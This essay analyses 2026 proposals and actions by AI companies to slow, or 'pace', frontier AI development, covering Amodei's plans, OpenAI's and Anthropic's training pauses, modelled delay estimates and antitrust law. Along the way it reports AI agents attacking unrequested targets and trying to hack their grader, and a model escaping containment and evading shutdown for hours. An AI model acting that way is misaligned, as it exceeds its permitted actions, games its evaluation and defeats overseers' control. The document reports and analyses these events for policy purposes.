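A frontier company can try to combine building with political work by slowing its own development somewhat and asking governments to slow everyone else's. The companies call this *pacing*, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that by August all the frontier companies had adopted the word, which is milder than "pause", and signed a public letter called Pacing the Frontier, though neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was stopping development.

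### What changed Amodei's mind

Amodei thinks the models of 2023 were too weak to make a pause worthwhile, but in September 2026 he called current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He thinks that if slowing down gave researchers another year or two before models became critically dangerous, they could use the time to reduce the risk greatly.

Two developments persuaded him that progress had to slow. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the grader scoring them. Some sacrificed their own runs to help the rest of the group.

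The attack did little damage, but Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That forecast is one executive's guess, so the attack itself is better evidence of the danger, especially since other companies, including Anthropic, have reported milder incidents of the same kind.

Amodei's argument about 2023 is weaker than it looks, because governments and companies needed time as well as researchers. Governments could have used a slower three years to set up regulators, train inspectors and begin talks with China. Companies could have improved their protection against theft. None of this required stronger models, and he is now asking for most of it to be done quickly.

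### The proposals

Amodei's September plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company hosts a team of these outside assessors, who check whether the company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished product.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of these agreements might be illegal.
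3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own and asked governments to require it of other companies. It made the second depend on its competitors and on government support, and left the third to governments. This division is convenient for Anthropic, since hosting evaluators barely slows a company down, while a limit on progress could make it lose the lead. But the first step also makes the others possible, because no company will slow down for long if it suspects that its rivals are cheating, and checking requires evaluators inside those companies.

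Amodei takes the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. But dozens of federal examiners were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. Evaluators can miss things too, and under Anthropic's voluntary arrangement they can report a danger but have no legal power to stop a training run.

By November the evaluators had started work, and Amodei proposed five elements for a federal law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Every frontier company would have to host embedded evaluators. A "speed limit" would require companies to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly stronger model to improve future ones.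 The government could block a model that passed a danger threshold unless safety and security had improved to match.

The speed limit, the newest of these, is meant to prevent recursive self-improvement that no human is involved in or able to follow. Companies have used AI for smaller research tasks for years, so it is hard to say where the danger begins. A waiting period avoids that problem by giving people time to study each new model before it helps build another.

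Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance with a federal law to protect companies from lawsuits. Both positions could cost Anthropic money, which makes it harder to dismiss his proposals as self-interest. Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with both positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the speed limit as an experiment. When one of its models advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on improving future models. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants the law to require, presumably because a longer wait would put Anthropic at a disadvantage until its rivals had to wait too.

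### What the companies stopped

OpenAI slowed down first. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in an unreleased model called Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's safety policy committed it to pausing development at that threshold. The table lists the main slowdowns by OpenAI and Anthropic in late summer and autumn 2026. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, and reinforcement learning is the later stage, which rewards a model for good answers and finished tasks.

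| Company and date | Stated reason | What stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Astra's possible hacking abilities and the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run stayed on hold | Smaller training runs and tests |
| OpenAI, late September | A research model got out of a restricted environment | Training and testing of its most capable models, and running them with tools | Work on weaker models |
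| OpenAI, announced 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" | The model's release | Work on making it safe enough |
| Anthropic, November to January | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind it | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Other research |

OpenAI's first pause is a rare case of a written safety threshold stopping work at a frontier company. Anthropic had removed a similar implied duty to pause from its own policy six months earlier. But OpenAI's pause was narrow and lasted only two weeks. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* says the company used that time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra within about five weeks of the August warning.

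The September pause followed a more alarming failure. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) describes how a model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in OpenAI's filtering of internet address lookups and used it to contact an outside chatbot while trying to answer a research question. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand.

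OpenAI abandoned that model's training and planned a fresh run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that frontier training now has no live internet access and that a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. These are improvements, and OpenAI might have made them more slowly if it had not paused training. The company told Condon that it expected to "hit pause" again (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

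OpenAI also had a commercial reason to slow down. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that demand for Astra strained OpenAI's computing capacity so badly that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. A company that is short of chips for paying customers loses less by pausing research. The safety reasons may still be true, but OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of how much it would sacrifice for safety.

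Anthropic's position shifted too. In August, according to Axios, it said its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Three months later it delayed a training run, though no incident had prompted the delay. One reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later stages anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake delay. The embedded evaluators could establish whether the delay was real if Anthropic lets them examine its training schedule and publish their findings.

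Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors didn't seem to think the delay would seriously hurt the business.

### How six weeks becomes three days

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

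The estimate comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI. The inputs are uncertain, so each result is the middle of a wide range. The important assumption behind the six-week delay is that Anthropic postpones one pretraining run while its research and development continues. Researchers can still run experiments and improve their methods, so the run uses better methods when it starts in January.

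A rough calculation shows why so little research is lost. Suppose the new model would make Anthropic's research 6 percent faster than the current one does. If Anthropic gets the new model 42 days late, it loses about two and a half days of research at the present pace (6 percent of 42). If the speedup were 50 percent, it would lose three weeks. So a delay like this should matter more as AI takes over more of the research.

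Lifland's group also modelled the waiting periods, assuming that companies apply them to every new model while AI is taking over AI research.

| Measure | What it delays | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | About 4 weeks |
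| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | Automation of nearly all office work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day wait slows progress more than the six-week delay because it recurs with each model and interrupts the process by which AI speeds up its own development. The figures for the legal version are generous because they are based on a rule that starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement, while Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. A company could try to avoid the wait by making many small improvements and arguing that none was significant.

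Competition limits the effect further. If Anthropic were two months ahead and stopped for six, it could delay the first dangerous system by at most two months, because a rival would then overtake it. If it were already behind, stopping might cause no delay at all. One company's restraint has more effect in Gan's model, because rivals can slow down in response.

Anthropic said it would spend the six-week delay protecting its model from theft and improving its alignment. If that work prevents one serious failure, the delay will have been worthwhile even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. The delay also gives Anthropic and its future regulators some practice at slowing down.

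Mowshowitz still doubts that a leading company can do much good this way. Anthropic's progress pushes its rivals towards superintelligence, and although its example also encourages them to adopt better safety practices, he thinks even the best practices Anthropic has in mind are badly inadequate. On that view, a company that keeps building can slow the field only if it secures a rule that binds everyone, including itself. OpenAI seems to agree that voluntary action won't be enough. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for collective action by the companies combined with government intervention, and promises detailed proposals on pacing soon.

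### Pause first, then negotiate?

Lifland and his colleagues would go much further than Amodei. They want the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to show China that it takes the danger seriously. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

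Amodei rejects a pause as "infeasible and undesirable". He cites AI's benefits, the danger of authoritarian states getting ahead, and his belief that careful companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei and Lifland's group disagree mainly about how long safety research needs. Amodei thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland's group thinks making the risk very small will take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. A nine-month lead would let the United States slow down alone if the work takes nine months, but it would cover only 15 percent of a five-year effort, and the rest of the time would have to come from an agreement.

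Amodei estimates that the best American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a purely domestic slowdown of a year or two could use up the whole lead. He wants to extend that lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips, and he also supports talks with China. But if export controls work less well than he hopes, his plan depends on an international agreement almost as much as Lifland's does.

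Pausing before the talks has risks too. If negotiations took nine months and then collapsed, the United States might have given up most of its advantage for nothing. China could also have a reason to drag out the talks while it caught up. But others may not believe a country that keeps racing while it proposes a slowdown, and its own companies will keep making the problem harder. A short pause with a fixed end date would limit the loss and still be a large enough sacrifice for China to notice.

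A national pause also needs a government that wants one. Condon reports that President Trump agreed with Xi Jinping in September to share information about AI dangers and coordinate on safety. The White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

Lifland and Amodei also differ on how a government should enforce a slowdown. Amodei would block models that pass a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* similarly proposes requiring structured safety documents before any company continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI hopes these documents will eventually become "safety cases", the detailed arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use.

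Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. Inspectors can count chips, but they must judge whether a safety argument is convincing, and experts still disagree about how to measure these risks. A cap therefore seems easier to enforce, especially across borders. But it treats careful and careless research alike, and companies would argue over which experiments count toward the limit.

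### The case against slowing down

Shortly after his meeting with Xi, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was "leading China by a lot". He thinks fears about AI are overblown. If he is right, a slowdown would cost money and delay medical advances for no good reason.

His point about the lead gives him less support. The larger the American lead, the less risky it is to spend a month testing a model. A very small lead would be a better reason to keep going, but it would also mean that a few months of racing probably wouldn't keep China behind for long.

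A more serious objection is that companies might not use a slowdown well. They could spend the extra months on products, or stockpile chips and ideas and then advance all at once when the limit ended. Amodei partly concedes this when he warns against pacing becoming an empty exercise. A waiting period would be easier to defend if it also required specific tests.

Some opponents also think the leading companies want a slowdown because it would keep smaller rivals from catching up. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption from competition law so that they can slow down together. The administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to shut out competitors. Karpf, a critic of the administration, also doubts that the companies should set the pace themselves.

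### What competition law forbids

American law bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal whatever the reason, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. For most others, they weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. A plaintiff could argue that an agreement to train weaker models, or release them later, limits output. A plaintiff who wins can recover three times their losses.

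Good intentions are a poor defence in antitrust cases. An American engineers' society banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against the society in 1978, holding that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that judges could not exempt an industry on the grounds that competition there might be dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down would have to explain why their agreement was different.

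Other forms of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) lists several, including testing each other's models, reporting incidents, developing standards and pooling computing power for safety research. These can improve products without reducing what anyone sells. An agreement to pause when a model crosses a danger threshold is harder to defend. Felstead adds that even an unfounded fear of prosecution can deter companies from cooperating, and quotes Anthropic's 2024 request for official guidance on what the law allows.

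That fear now has some foundation. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei published his first pacing essay, a plaintiff named Buist sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division over an alleged pact to slow development. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *The Buist lawsuit credibly argues*, thinks the case is weakest in showing that such a recent agreement has already harmed customers. Buist also has to prove that the companies made an agreement, because several companies can reach the same conclusion separately and each may lawfully delay its own model.

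Public promises can still cause legal trouble if they look like offers to competitors. In 2010 the truck rental company U-Haul settled a Federal Trade Commission complaint that it had invited a competitor to raise prices, partly through remarks its chief executive made on a call with investors. The commission can object even if the companies never reach a deal. A chief executive who wants to say "we will slow down if our rivals do" should therefore probably say it to Congress, as a request for a rule. American law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a rule, even one that would reduce competition.

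### What governments could permit

The government has several ways to allow more cooperation without a broad antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller argues that existing law leaves companies more room than the public debate suggests. The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement in advance and tell the companies whether it intends to sue. A favorable answer gives them some reassurance, but private plaintiffs like Buist can still sue.

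Congress has also passed a law limiting the damages that registered joint research ventures can face. The law is designed for companies that do research together, so it suits joint safety testing better than a promise to do less research. Felstead suggests using it, along with laws on sharing information, as a model for new protections. According to *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026), Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow exemption in July for AI companies that share information about threats. The exemption would help spread warnings but wouldn't cover a joint slowdown.

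The Defense Production Act, which the Pentagon threatened to use against Anthropic, offers a stronger option. It lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence and gives the participants a defence against antitrust claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Officials could supervise a similar agreement on frontier training if the president wanted one.

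A broad antitrust exemption would be risky because executives allowed to discuss the speed of research could easily move on to prices, customers and wages. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety rules and antitrust protection. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and prefer structured talks on safety.

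A company that asks for both a law and an antitrust exemption may be sincere, since a law may take years and companies could agree on a limit in weeks. But the exemption should be narrow. It could cover only the training and internal use of frontier models, expire after a year or two, and require officials to attend the meetings and publish the terms. It could also let smaller developers object, since they have the most to lose if the leading companies use the agreement to limit competition.

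Even a well-written antitrust exemption would only permit companies to slow down. Any of them could refuse to join, or leave when it thought it was about to win, and Chinese developers would be outside the agreement from the start. Companies could not opt out of a law that imposed the same waiting period on every developer selling in the United States, though Chinese developers that don't sell there would still be outside it. The law would also need no antitrust exemption, because companies would not have to agree on anything with one another.
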